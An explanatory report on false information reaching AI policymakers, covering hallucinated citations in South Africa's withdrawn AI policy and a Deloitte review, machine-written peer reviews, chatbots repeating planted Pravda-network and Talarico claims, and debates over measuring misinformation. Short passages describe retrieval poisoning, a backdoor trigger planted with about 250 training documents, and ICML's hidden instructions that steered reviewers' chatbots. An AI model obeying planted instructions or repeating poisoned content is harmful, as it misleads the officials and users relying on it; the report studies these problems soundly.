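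Some parts of a finding go out of date faster than others. The support agents who had two months' experience and used the assistant did as well as agents who had six months' experience and didn't use it. The size of that advantage depends on the tool, and a newer one might produce a much bigger gain or do the job without the agent. The explanation, that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to new ones, may hold for longer. The analyst gave the dates of both studies in the text, so a careful reader can allow for their age. If a staff member copies only the result into a memo, the memo's readers can't do this, and its date will make the finding look new.

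## False references, machine-written papers and chatbot answers

People made the mistakes about ransomware and water, but language models also introduce errors. A model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, so when asked for a source, it can produce an author, a title and page numbers that look right but belong to no real work. This is called a hallucinated citation. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, argues that these errors differ from ordinary misinformation because nobody behind them holds a false belief or wants to deceive. Such errors have appeared in government documents and research papers. Chatbots also repeat falsehoods they find online, some of which people put there on purpose.

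### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's official gazette published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for public comment. The 86-page document, which Cabinet had already approved, proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board, an AI Regulatory Authority and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. It also proposed tax breaks and grants for companies, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

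Two weeks later, reporters checked the 67 entries in the reference list. News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six were made up and gave five examples. One cited the "AI Policy Journal", which the reporters could not find. The other four cited articles that did not appear in the real journals they named. The managing editor of the South African Journal of Philosophy said nobody with the first author's surname had ever published there.

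Later accounts garbled the count. Of the 67 entries, 28 are submissions from companies, public bodies and individuals about an earlier framework, so the six fakes make up about 15% of the other 39. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) puts the share at "at least 10%" of academic references. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) changes "at least six" to "as many as six", which turns a minimum into a maximum. News24 had said it could not establish the full number.

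The department first told News24 that the "technical referencing matters" did not affect the policy's substance. On 26 April, 16 days after publication, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. He said in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and that, most plausibly, someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

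### How the references got through

Officials gave Parliament a partial explanation on 26 May. By then the department had suspended two staff members, who acknowledged that ChatGPT had been used without disclosure in editing the policy, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a document from Chile that staff had translated from Spanish as background material. When the committee's chairperson asked whether the false references in the policy came from that document, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it.

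The Chilean explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because all five titles that News24 listed mention South Africa or Africa, and a Chilean document would have little reason to cite five articles about AI law and ethics in Africa. Someone could have asked a chatbot to adapt the Chilean text, and the chatbot could have replaced the sources with African-sounding ones. That would fit both parts of the officials' account, but it is a guess, and the department does not appear to have published findings that would confirm it or rule it out.

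Nobody caught the false references during internal review, in the minister's office or in Cabinet. "We did not individually go through the verification of each reference," Malatsi told MPs, ITWeb reported. Some MPs worried that the two suspended officials were scapegoats, and Malatsi accepted that the department had a problem with its systems as well as its people. When MPs asked whether the government had the expertise to lead AI policy itself, he said it did not. He had already appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the new draft and its references.

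Days before the communications department acted, Home Affairs suspended two officials over false references in a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which Cabinet had also approved (both cases reported in TechCentral, 2026). News24 had again found the errors. Large parts of the reference list were unverifiable or plainly fictitious, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). One newsroom found both cases, so there may well be others in documents that no journalist has checked.

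### Whether the policy rested on them

Nomalanga Mashinini, who teaches cyber law at the University of the Witwatersrand, argues in The African Mirror's *South Africa’s AI policy cited fake research, created by AI* that the public can't know how much the false sources shaped the policy until the department explains which sections they affected. The draft's footnotes give a partial answer, since the first 24, which run from the definitions of AI to the policy's objectives, cite none of the five references that News24 listed. A source that appears only in the reference list doesn't support any particular sentence, so deleting it would leave the policy unchanged.

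The main proposals also have other visible origins. The draft's explanatory note credits a 2024 framework, 32 submissions on it and consultations within government. DLA Piper also names the EU's AI Act and principles from UNESCO and the OECD. The false references therefore probably did little to shape the policy. But a model that supplied references may also have supplied some of the text, where an error would be much harder to spot than a journal that doesn't exist.

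Some of the draft's weaknesses had nothing to do with hallucination, and removing six references would not have fixed them. The draft gives no source for its claim that AI will contribute $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030. A footnote cites a 2008 article for the planning method that frames the whole policy, but the reference list gives a 2023 article by the same author instead. DLA Piper points out that the draft does not specify who would pay for the compensation fund, or how much explanation of an AI decision would be "sufficient".

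The clearest harm was delay. Cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and the department aimed to publish a new draft in January 2027. By September the date had slipped to March (Whitehead, *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography*, 2026). Cabinet must approve the redraft before the public can see it (Whitehead, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, 2026). In November the officials rewriting it told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026).

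The scandal doesn't explain every setback. In *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, Whitehead (2026) attributes the country's absence from a map of national AI strategies directly to the collapse. But public comment on the draft was due to run until 10 June, so the policy might not have been final by August even without the scandal. The draft also appeared after the 2025/26 financial year had ended, though its own timetable called for a finished policy within that year.

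### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The consultancy Deloitte had made a similar mistake a year earlier. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review that Deloitte had written, for about A$440,000, of the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

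The Australian department maintained that the substance was sound, as the South African department had at first, and it left the recommendations unchanged. But the new version replaced some single false references with several real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. Such a claim may still be true, but its references don't show how the writer reached it, and an official who looks them up is checking a justification found afterwards.

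The invented quotation was probably more dangerous than any of the false South African references that News24 listed. Someone who relies on a made-up passage from a judgment may get the law wrong, whereas someone who believes that a nonexistent article on AI ethics exists has learned almost nothing false about AI.

### False citations in AI research

Research papers contain hallucinated citations too, and officials draw on those papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 hallucinated citations in about 50 (roughly 1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. All had passed peer review. *GhostCite* (2026), an academic study of 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences, found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of papers published between 2020 and 2025, with a sharp rise in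 the final year.

The share of papers with a false reference, one in a hundred, is much higher than the share of references that are false. The papers in *GhostCite* had about 39 references each. At that rate, the NeurIPS papers would contain nearly 190,000 references, and the 100 false ones that GPTZero found would be about one in 1,900. NeurIPS responded that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That is true, but a wrong reference does mean that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up that source.

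Citation checkers search databases and the web for each title and author. They can wrongly flag a report that isn't online or a real paper whose title is badly garbled, so a person has to confirm each error. They also don't detect when a real paper fails to support the sentence citing it. Counts of hallucinated citations leave out this error, which may be more common than hallucination.

Models invent references much more often on some subjects than others. *GhostCite* tested 13 models in 40 fields and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of their references, depending on the model. Shao cites a study in which ChatGPT made up only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. Models are more reliable where they have learned from plenty of good, consistent text, and there is little of it on a topic such as the regulation of AI in one African country.

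### Machine-written papers and reviews

Models can also write whole papers and peer reviews. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, another company that sells detection software, analysed the papers and reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. It classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews and 1% of the 19,490 papers as fully AI-generated.

Pangram's detector is a neural network trained on pairs of documents, one written by a person and the other a language model's imitation on the same subject and of similar length. This pairing makes the network learn differences in style instead of topic. To estimate how often the detector labels human writing as machine-written, Pangram ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before most reviewers had access to language models. The company reported a false positive rate of about one in 1,000 or lower.

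The figure for reviews would stay high even if the detector were much less accurate. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of human reviews, the true share of machine-written reviews would still be about 17%. The figure for papers is more sensitive to errors. If the software wrongly flagged just 1% of human papers, those mistakes would account for about 195 of the 199 papers Pangram flagged.

Earlier detectors were far less accurate for some writers. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English exam essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Pangram's test on the 2022 reviews partly eases this worry, since many ICLR reviewers aren't native speakers either. Detectors also miss machine-written text that someone has reworded.

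Liang and colleagues used a different method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), which estimates the machine-written share of a large collection without judging any single document. Some words are much more common in AI text than in human text. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a batch of reviews, about a tenth of the batch is AI text, because

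observed rate = (1 − a) × human rate + a × AI rate

and a = (2 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.1. With many words instead of one, the researchers estimated that models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The method overestimates if people pick up the models' favourite words and start using them themselves.

To detect AI-written reviews, organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning hid instructions in the submitted papers telling any language model to put certain phrases in its review. Some reviewers who had agreed not to use AI submitted reviews containing the phrases, and in March 2026 the conference rejected nearly 500 papers connected to those reviewers. A person is extremely unlikely to write the phrases by chance, so the method produces few false accusations. It catches only reviewers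 who give a chatbot the whole file and don't notice the odd wording, so it gives a minimum count of those who broke their agreement.

Reviews are less independent when reviewers rely on the same model. If three reviewers ask it about a paper, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion, as with the five consultants' reports that all copied one investigation. A machine-written review can still be good, and a model may well find an error that a tired reviewer would miss. But an official who sees "peer-reviewed" on a paper can't tell whether a model wrote the reviews.

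Since 31 October 2025, the preprint server arXiv has responded by taking computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. It had been receiving hundreds of computer science review articles a month, most of them little more than annotated bibliographies. Busy policy advisers are most likely to read these two kinds of paper, because a review summarises a field and a position paper recommends what to do. The rule keeps out many papers that add little, but it can delay a good review by months, long enough for some findings in the field to go out of date.

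### Planting text for chatbots to repeat

Large language model (LLM) grooming means publishing text in bulk so that chatbots will learn or find it and repeat it. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, popularised the term in early 2025 to describe the Pravda network. This network, also called Portal Kombat, is a set of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The group estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites had few human visitors, the group suspected that the articles were intended for software.

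One way planted text can reach a chatbot's answers is through training, when a developer adjusts a model to predict an enormous amount of text. Other text on the same subject may outweigh a false claim. The claim can't affect answers until the developer releases the model, often months later, but it may then persist until the developer retrains the model.

In retrieval, the chatbot runs a search when someone asks a question, reads a few of the results and bases its answer on them. A false page only needs to rank among those results to affect the answer. The effect can appear within hours, and it ends once the page disappears or better pages outrank it. A page can also mislead a chatbot without anyone intending it to. Shao describes how Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

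Experiments suggest that both routes need little text. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false texts for each target question to a database of millions of texts, and the model gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. They knew the questions in advance and wrote the texts to match them, which is harder to do against a commercial search engine. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 training documents could implant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, though the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. Changing a model's answer about a well-known fact would probably be much harder, because so many other documents contradict the false claim.

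### How often chatbots repeat the Pravda network

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. Most of those references came up on narrow subjects that reputable sources had barely covered, gaps that researchers call data voids. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots cited the network because little else was available. They saw little evidence that anyone had successfully groomed the chatbots.

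The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Its figure therefore partly measures how chatbots respond to people who ask for falsehoods. The lower estimate would be a better guide for an official with an honest question, though Alyukov and colleagues describe their study as small. Both audits are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced most of the tested models.

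If data voids are the main cause, the number of planted pages matters less than the number of reliable ones. A single false page could determine a chatbot's answer on a subject that nobody else has written about, while a million false articles about a heavily reported war may have very little effect.

### The Talarico video

A breaking story creates a data void for a few hours, even when the people in it are famous. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that also published the false stories about an Armenian data center.

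The next morning NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as Jessica Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google's AI Overview also repeated it, citing pages that didn't mention the accusation. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterm elections.

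Brandt writes that the models "absorbed" the video's content. The answers came less than a day after the video, so the models almost certainly retrieved that content rather than learning it in training. It's also unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. As Brandt acknowledges, the group may just have benefited from them, and it had used a very similar accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election.

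The evidence doesn't establish Brandt's larger claim that chatbots helped the falsehood reach a much broader audience than any social media post could. The video's view count is known, but nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning or what answers they got. The concern about credibility is easier to support, because a chatbot's answer comes without the strange account name and angry replies that might make a reader on X suspicious.

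### Planted falsehoods about AI policy

There appears to be no documented case of a chatbot repeating a planted falsehood about an AI bill, a data center permit or a safety decision. Foreign state media have published many articles about American data centers, but nobody has shown that chatbots repeated false claims from them. This is fairly weak evidence that chatbots don't repeat such falsehoods, because auditors have mostly asked them about wars and elections.

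AI policy has many data voids of its own. The day after a developer announces a data center in a small county, the only pages about its water use may be the developer's press release and an opponent's leaflet. A bill that a committee amended last night may have no accurate summary. A planning official or legislative aide who asks a chatbot about either could get one side's account stated as fact, even if nobody has planted false information.

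South Africa's false references could also spread this way. Copies of the withdrawn draft are still online, and a chatbot that searches for research on South African AI law might find the invented articles listed in a government document. It would probably also find news reports about the five that News24 listed. If the draft's references include other fakes that nobody has identified, no report exists to warn the chatbot or its user.

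### Officials who use chatbots

Some AI policymakers have used chatbots in their work. In March 2025 New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts to appear on. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often consulted chatbots for a second opinion. Neither case shows that a wrong answer affected a decision.

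Two days after Malatsi withdrew the South African draft, the British technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that officials used AI mostly to check and critique draft legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026). Checking a draft this way is safer than asking a model for facts, because the official already has a text to compare with the model's comments.

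The British government also offers staff ready-made prompts for drafting advice to ministers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Ministers*, its guidance tells them to read the draft through to make sure it is accurate and relevant. That would not have been enough to catch the false references in South Africa, because they looked ordinary.

Governments have also built their own AI tools, though their commitment to them varies. Britain closed Redbox, which helped civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings, and Parlex, which searched decades of parliamentary debates, as it shifted money and staff towards replacing old computer systems (Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*). In Australia, by contrast, the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026) describes a government chatbot with answers that auditors can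 inspect, and a training site that more than 3,900 public servants, about 2% of the federal workforce, have used.

These are counts of tools and users, not errors. The closest measurement of errors comes from a 2025 study in which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about current events. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources. If chatbot answers to officials' questions about AI policy are at all similar, ordinary mistakes are a much bigger problem for officials than planted ones.

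Officials asked how often they use AI would probably underestimate it. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% realised it. An aide who searches for a bill and reads the AI-generated summary at the top of the page has used a language model, but may not think of it that way.

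## How much misinformation about AI there is

Nobody appears to have estimated how much false information about AI reaches the people who make decisions about it. The cases described so far include figures such as six invented references in a South African policy and 18 million fake comments on internet rules, but these measure different things and can't be added together. Researchers also disagree about whether misinformation in general does as much harm as governments fear. Most of their evidence concerns voters and patients, so it provides little information about officials.

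### Items, exposure, beliefs and decisions

A figure about misinformation can measure how many false items someone produced, how many people saw them, how many people changed their beliefs, or how many decisions came out differently. Each count needs a total to compare it with. It is hard to interpret the number of fake comments without knowing how many were genuine, or the number of views without knowing how many viewers had a say in the decision.

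The number of false items can be a poor guide to their effect on decisions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a campaign publishes 10,000 false posts about a data center. Officials see 1% of them, one sighting in 50 changes an official's mind, and one changed mind in ten changes a vote. On average, the campaign changes 0.2 votes. Suppose instead that a consultant sends one false report to the five members of a county board, and each has an even chance of being persuaded by it. If one changed mind in ten again changes a vote, the report changes 0.25 votes on average, slightly more than the 10,000 posts.

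Decisions can also change without anyone believing a falsehood. South Africa's government withdrew its AI policy because reporters had discovered the false references in it, though those references had probably had little effect on the policy's content. A board member who receives 20,000 angry emails may vote differently out of fear of the voters, whatever the emails claim.

| Case | Figure | What it measures | What is missing |
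|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality comments, 2017 | About 18 million fakes among 22 million comments | Items | How many the commissioners or their staff read |
| Southern California air board | More than 20,000 emails | Items | The share sent without the named person's consent |
| Chinese accounts on X | About 200 accounts posting on AI and energy | Items (accounts) | How many people saw the posts, and how large the whole debate was |
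| Foreign state media on data centers | Roughly 700 mentions | Items | How many were false, and how much the outlets published in total |
| Urban Legend's influencers | More than 8,000 posts with tracking links, most not about AI | Items | How many legislators saw the posts about AI |
| Papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference | At least 100 false citations in about 50 of 4,841 papers | Items | How many readers relied on one |
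| Chatbots and the Pravda network | False claims in about a third of 450 test answers | Items | How often real users ask such questions |
| "Indiana Life" Facebook page | 44,000 followers | Possible exposure | How many saw its posts on data centers, and how many live in Indiana |
| Talarico video | More than 850,000 viewers within a day | Exposure | How many could vote in Texas, and how many believed it |
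| Claim that China funded a Utah nonprofit | One state senator admitted he had believed it | Beliefs | How many other officials heard it |
| Claims about California's SB 1047 | Legislators softened the standard of care | Decisions, probably | What they would have done without the claims |
| South Africa's AI policy | The minister withdrew it after 16 days | Decisions | How many references were false, and what relied on them |

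Seven of the twelve figures count items. Only the last three concern beliefs or decisions, and each describes a single episode, so none of them shows how often such episodes happen.

### Why production is a poor guide to effect

In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six covert networks that had commented on that year's US midterm elections. Technical signs linked three of the networks to China and three to Iran. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) reported that the networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and that 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes. The number of tweets alone would make the networks seem much more successful than they were.

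Likes are an imperfect measure of attention, because people read many posts without liking them and a covert network can like its own posts. The 84% may also exaggerate the failure if the total includes retweets, because Twitter credits a like on a retweet to the original post. The total could include many retweets, since at least one account produced more than 300 a day.

The networks also varied widely in success. One network of 16 accounts wrote only about 3% of the tweets but got 1.36 million likes, an average of 55 per tweet. Its members joined "follow-back" circles, in which users who share a political cause agree to follow one another, and one account gained more than 24,000 followers this way. The network's most-liked tweet was about the Ukrainian president turning down asylum abroad, so even this network's popularity doesn't show that many people saw a falsehood about the midterms.

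*Unheard Voice*, a report on other covert campaigns that Twitter and Meta identified, describes a similar pattern. Most posts drew very little reaction, and fewer than one in five of the accounts and pages had over 1,000 followers. But some covert networks do find an audience. In 2020, Facebook users with no connection to the American marketing firm Rally Forge reshared posts from its fake accounts millions of times.

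DiResta sums up the lesson as "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and adds that some on the left confused the two when it came to "Russian bots" after the 2016 election. An official who hears that a foreign government has published thousands of posts about data centers learns something about that government's intentions, but would have to ask who saw the posts to learn about their effect.

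### What fact-checkers have counted

The British Government Office for Science commissioned one of the broadest recent reviews of the subject, *False and Misleading Information* (2026). Baird, Zhang and colleagues summarised 228 research reviews, 61% of them about health, and consulted outside experts. They found no standard way to measure the harm that false information does, and the experts disagreed about its scale. Some warned against assuming that misinformation does more harm now than in the past.

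Baird and colleagues coded 56 months of briefings from the European Digital Media Observatory, which compiles the work of fact-checkers across Europe, to see what kinds of false information circulate. Their 11 categories include health, immigration and elections. One covers AI-generated content, such as a faked recording of a politician, but none covers false claims about AI. A false story about a data center draining a town's wells might be coded under climate or "miscellaneous", and nobody could tell from the categories how many similar stories there were.

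By December 2025, AI-generated items made up 16% of the false content in the briefings, the highest share so far. This figure covers only items that fact-checkers chose to examine, so it doesn't measure how much of what Europeans read is false. The average number of active topics per month also rose, from 3.0 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025–26. Part of that rise is probably because fact-checkers only began tracking AI-generated content as a separate category in March 2023. A topic can also be active because of a few stories or a few hundred.

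Growth figures can be even harder to interpret. Baird and colleagues repeat an estimate by the EU's diplomatic service that foreign influence activities using AI grew by 259% in Europe in 2025. The percentage alone doesn't show whether incidents rose from 10 to about 36 or from 1,000 to 3,590.

British fact-checkers may miss many claims about AI. Full Fact, a charity, mostly checks claims about the economy, health, immigration and education, and BBC Verify concentrates on international conflicts and large disinformation campaigns. Researchers also have fewer tools to measure exposure to misinformation, because Meta closed CrowdTangle, which they used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and X charges very high fees for its data.

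Estimates of how common misinformation is can vary widely, even for a well-studied topic. One review cited by Baird and colleagues combined 102 studies of misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines. Its estimates of how common such misinformation was in the general population ranged from 2.5% to 55.4%. A single figure for a subject as broad as AI would probably be even less reliable.

Surveys mostly ask people how they feel about AI, so they don't measure how common false beliefs about it are. Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose a data center in their community, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them hold a false belief about data centers. No survey appears to have tested officials on facts about AI.

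Some of the missing figures would not be hard to produce. Researchers could take a year of legislative hearings on AI, list the factual claims that witnesses and members made, and check a random sample. If about 5% of the claims were false, roughly 460 checks would usually be enough to estimate the false share to within two percentage points. Researchers would have to judge each claim by what was known on the day of the hearing, since a correct statement about what AI can't do may be wrong six months later.

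### Whether "misinformation" can be counted at all

Those researchers would also have to decide which claims to call misinformation, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that the category is sound. In *Misinformation Mistakes*, he argues that people who use it treat whole sets of claims as a single package, even though the evidence for each may be very different, and that they often confuse whether a claim is well supported with whether it is morally objectionable.

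The dispute over SB 1047 shows how this could distort a count. The claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse was false, and the claim about fine-tuning was accurate but misleading. The claim about shutting models down concerned an unclear passage in the bill, and the warning that companies would leave California was a prediction. Researchers could count between one and four of these as misinformation, depending on how strictly they define it.

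Winsberg is partly concerned about how governments and companies might use the category of misinformation. In a review of a book by the philosopher Paul Thagard, Winsberg (2024) notes that Thagard considers misinformation urgent enough to justify restricting speech that the law ordinarily protects. People who disagree about what counts as misinformation will also disagree about which speech to restrict.

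The experts Baird and colleagues consulted were wary of this kind of argument. They said that people sometimes exploit disagreements over definitions to discredit research on false information, and that scholars agree about the main terms more than critics suggest. They also wanted policy to focus on how information affects its audience. Winsberg's objection is a good reason to distrust totals. It is a much weaker reason to distrust findings about individual claims, because a reporter can establish, for example, that a journal article doesn't exist without first defining misinformation.

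### What 272 experts expected

Because so little has been measured, some researchers have asked experts for their judgment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts from 37 countries compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

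For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 71 claimed expertise in false information.

False information came fifth, with an average severity of 3.44 out of 5. The top three risks tied at 3.49, so the exact ranking means little. On average, the experts gave false information a 12.8% chance (confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%) of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. When they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

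Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as AI systems inadvertently generating or spreading false information, so this is not a finding about misinformation on AI policy. Their definition covers a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine, but it covers a lobbyist's false claim about an AI bill only if an AI system produced or spread it.

The percentages are also opinions about the future, so they don't measure any of the four quantities. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.

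Some of the experts disagreed widely in their written comments. One argued that nobody who develops or uses AI is safe from false information, because none of them has a reliable way to check facts at scale. This expert mentioned software projects struggling with false, AI-generated bug reports, and asked, "How many AI policies are being influenced by false information? All of them?" Another expert doubted that the public was extremely vulnerable. This expert wrote that people already know little and absorb plenty of misinformation from sources such as television news, so "the extra misinformation harm actually has a ceiling".

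The two may disagree less than they seem to, because the first was writing mainly about developers, researchers and executives, and the second about the general public. AI could add little to the public's confusion but a lot to the work of people who check reports for a living. Neither offered measurements, though, and the suggestion that false information influences every AI policy was only a rhetorical question.

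At least one commenter made a clear mistake, justifying a high rating by saying that losses from scams were "well above the catastrophic $20B level". The published scale sets that level at $100 billion.

### The case that the alarm is overstated

Some researchers think fears about misinformation go beyond the evidence. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) examine predictions that AI-generated falsehoods would upend elections. They argue that a flood of such falsehoods would matter only if AI helped liars more than honest writers, the falsehoods reached people and held their attention, and people found them persuasive. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the other two.

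Simon and Altay think limited attention is the main obstacle to AI misinformation reaching people. During an election, voters already see more messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few sources they trust. Most of the many falsehoods on the internet before language models existed went unnoticed. Simon and Altay quote a 2024 review by Budak and colleagues, which found "low exposure to false and inflammatory content" and concluded that most of this exposure is among a narrow fringe who look for such material. If demand limits how much misinformation people read, producing more of it will have little effect.

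Persuasion is difficult too. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. People are also better at recognising false news than many assume. In studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, people could usually tell false stories from true ones, and were more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one.

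Simon and Altay think the alarm is poorly supported. The disasters that commentators predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. People also tend to think that others are more gullible than they are, which makes misinformation seem more dangerous. The philosopher Daniel Williams similarly called the panic misguided in Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?* (2022). The World Economic Forum's 2026 report on global risks puts false information among the most severe. The report draws on the views of more than 1,300 experts, leaders and policymakers, so it is good evidence that influential people are worried, but not that the risk is as severe as they think.

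Baird and colleagues cite evidence against the sceptics. In a review of 64 randomised trials, exposure to health misinformation harmed people's knowledge, attitudes or intentions in 49% of cases. Other studies have linked misinformation and partisan media to hate crimes and to lower compliance with Covid-19 rules. These findings contradict the sceptics less directly than they may seem to, because participants in a trial have to look at the material, whereas Simon and Altay's main point is that few people would otherwise see it. Partisan media also publish a great deal that is true.

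The two sides disagree more directly about repetition. Baird and colleagues write that the "illusory truth effect", in which people come to believe a statement because they keep hearing it, is robust even when the statement contradicts what they know. Simon and Altay reply that the effect disappears when people don't trust the source. In one study, hearing Donald Trump's false statements repeatedly made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. If Simon and Altay are right, an official is more likely to be misled by a false claim that a trusted colleague keeps repeating than by thousands of posts from strangers.

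Part of the sceptics' case is also becoming outdated. In July 2025, Simon and Altay relied on a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news. Chatbot use has grown a great deal since then.

### Whether the evidence applies to officials

Average effects on the public can hide large effects on a few people with power. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, so a random survey of 10,000 adults would, on average, include fewer than one of them. A study could correctly find that a false claim reached hardly anyone and still miss the committee that relied on it. In Southern California, the air board's decision would have been reversed if two members had voted differently.

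One of the Iran-linked networks from 2022 reached politicians despite having a small following. Its main account, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive campaign group. It had 2,244 followers, and its most popular tweet drew 612 reactions. John Fetterman, then a candidate for the US Senate, and several other candidates it had promoted replied to thank it for its support. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and a television station in Washington quoted one of its tweets. DiResta and colleagues describe the candidates' replies as mostly polite formalities, and nothing suggests that any of them changed a position.

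False information can also do harm by taking up attention. The air district's staff had to track down supposed senders, and South Africa's officials have spent months redrafting their policy. Studies of how many people believe a falsehood don't measure this harm.

Trust can suffer as well. During the 2024 presidential campaign, a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd at Kamala Harris's plane were fake because the plane's side showed no reflection of the crowd. The plane was angled away from the crowd, and thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024). The public had heard months of warnings about AI fakes by then, which may have made the claim easier to believe. The case supports both sides of the debate, because both fakes and exaggerated warnings about them can make people doubt genuine evidence.

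The sceptics' evidence comes almost entirely from voters and consumers. Many voters have long-standing party loyalties and can skip whatever they dislike, but a federal agency can't disregard the comments it receives on a proposed rule, and a legislator new to AI may have no firm views on it. Simon and Altay themselves write that flooding is concerning when people are very unsure whom to trust and can't control what they see. Some regulators and legislatures probably meet both conditions.

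Other parts of their argument apply to officials quite well. If people mostly accept falsehoods that suit them, a politician who wants a data center built is likely to believe the claim that China is paying the project's opponents. Trusted sources can also protect officials, though less reliably than the sceptics suggest. The Congressional Research Service gave Congress a false finding about AI and scientists, but it corrected its briefing on the day MIT disowned the paper behind the finding.

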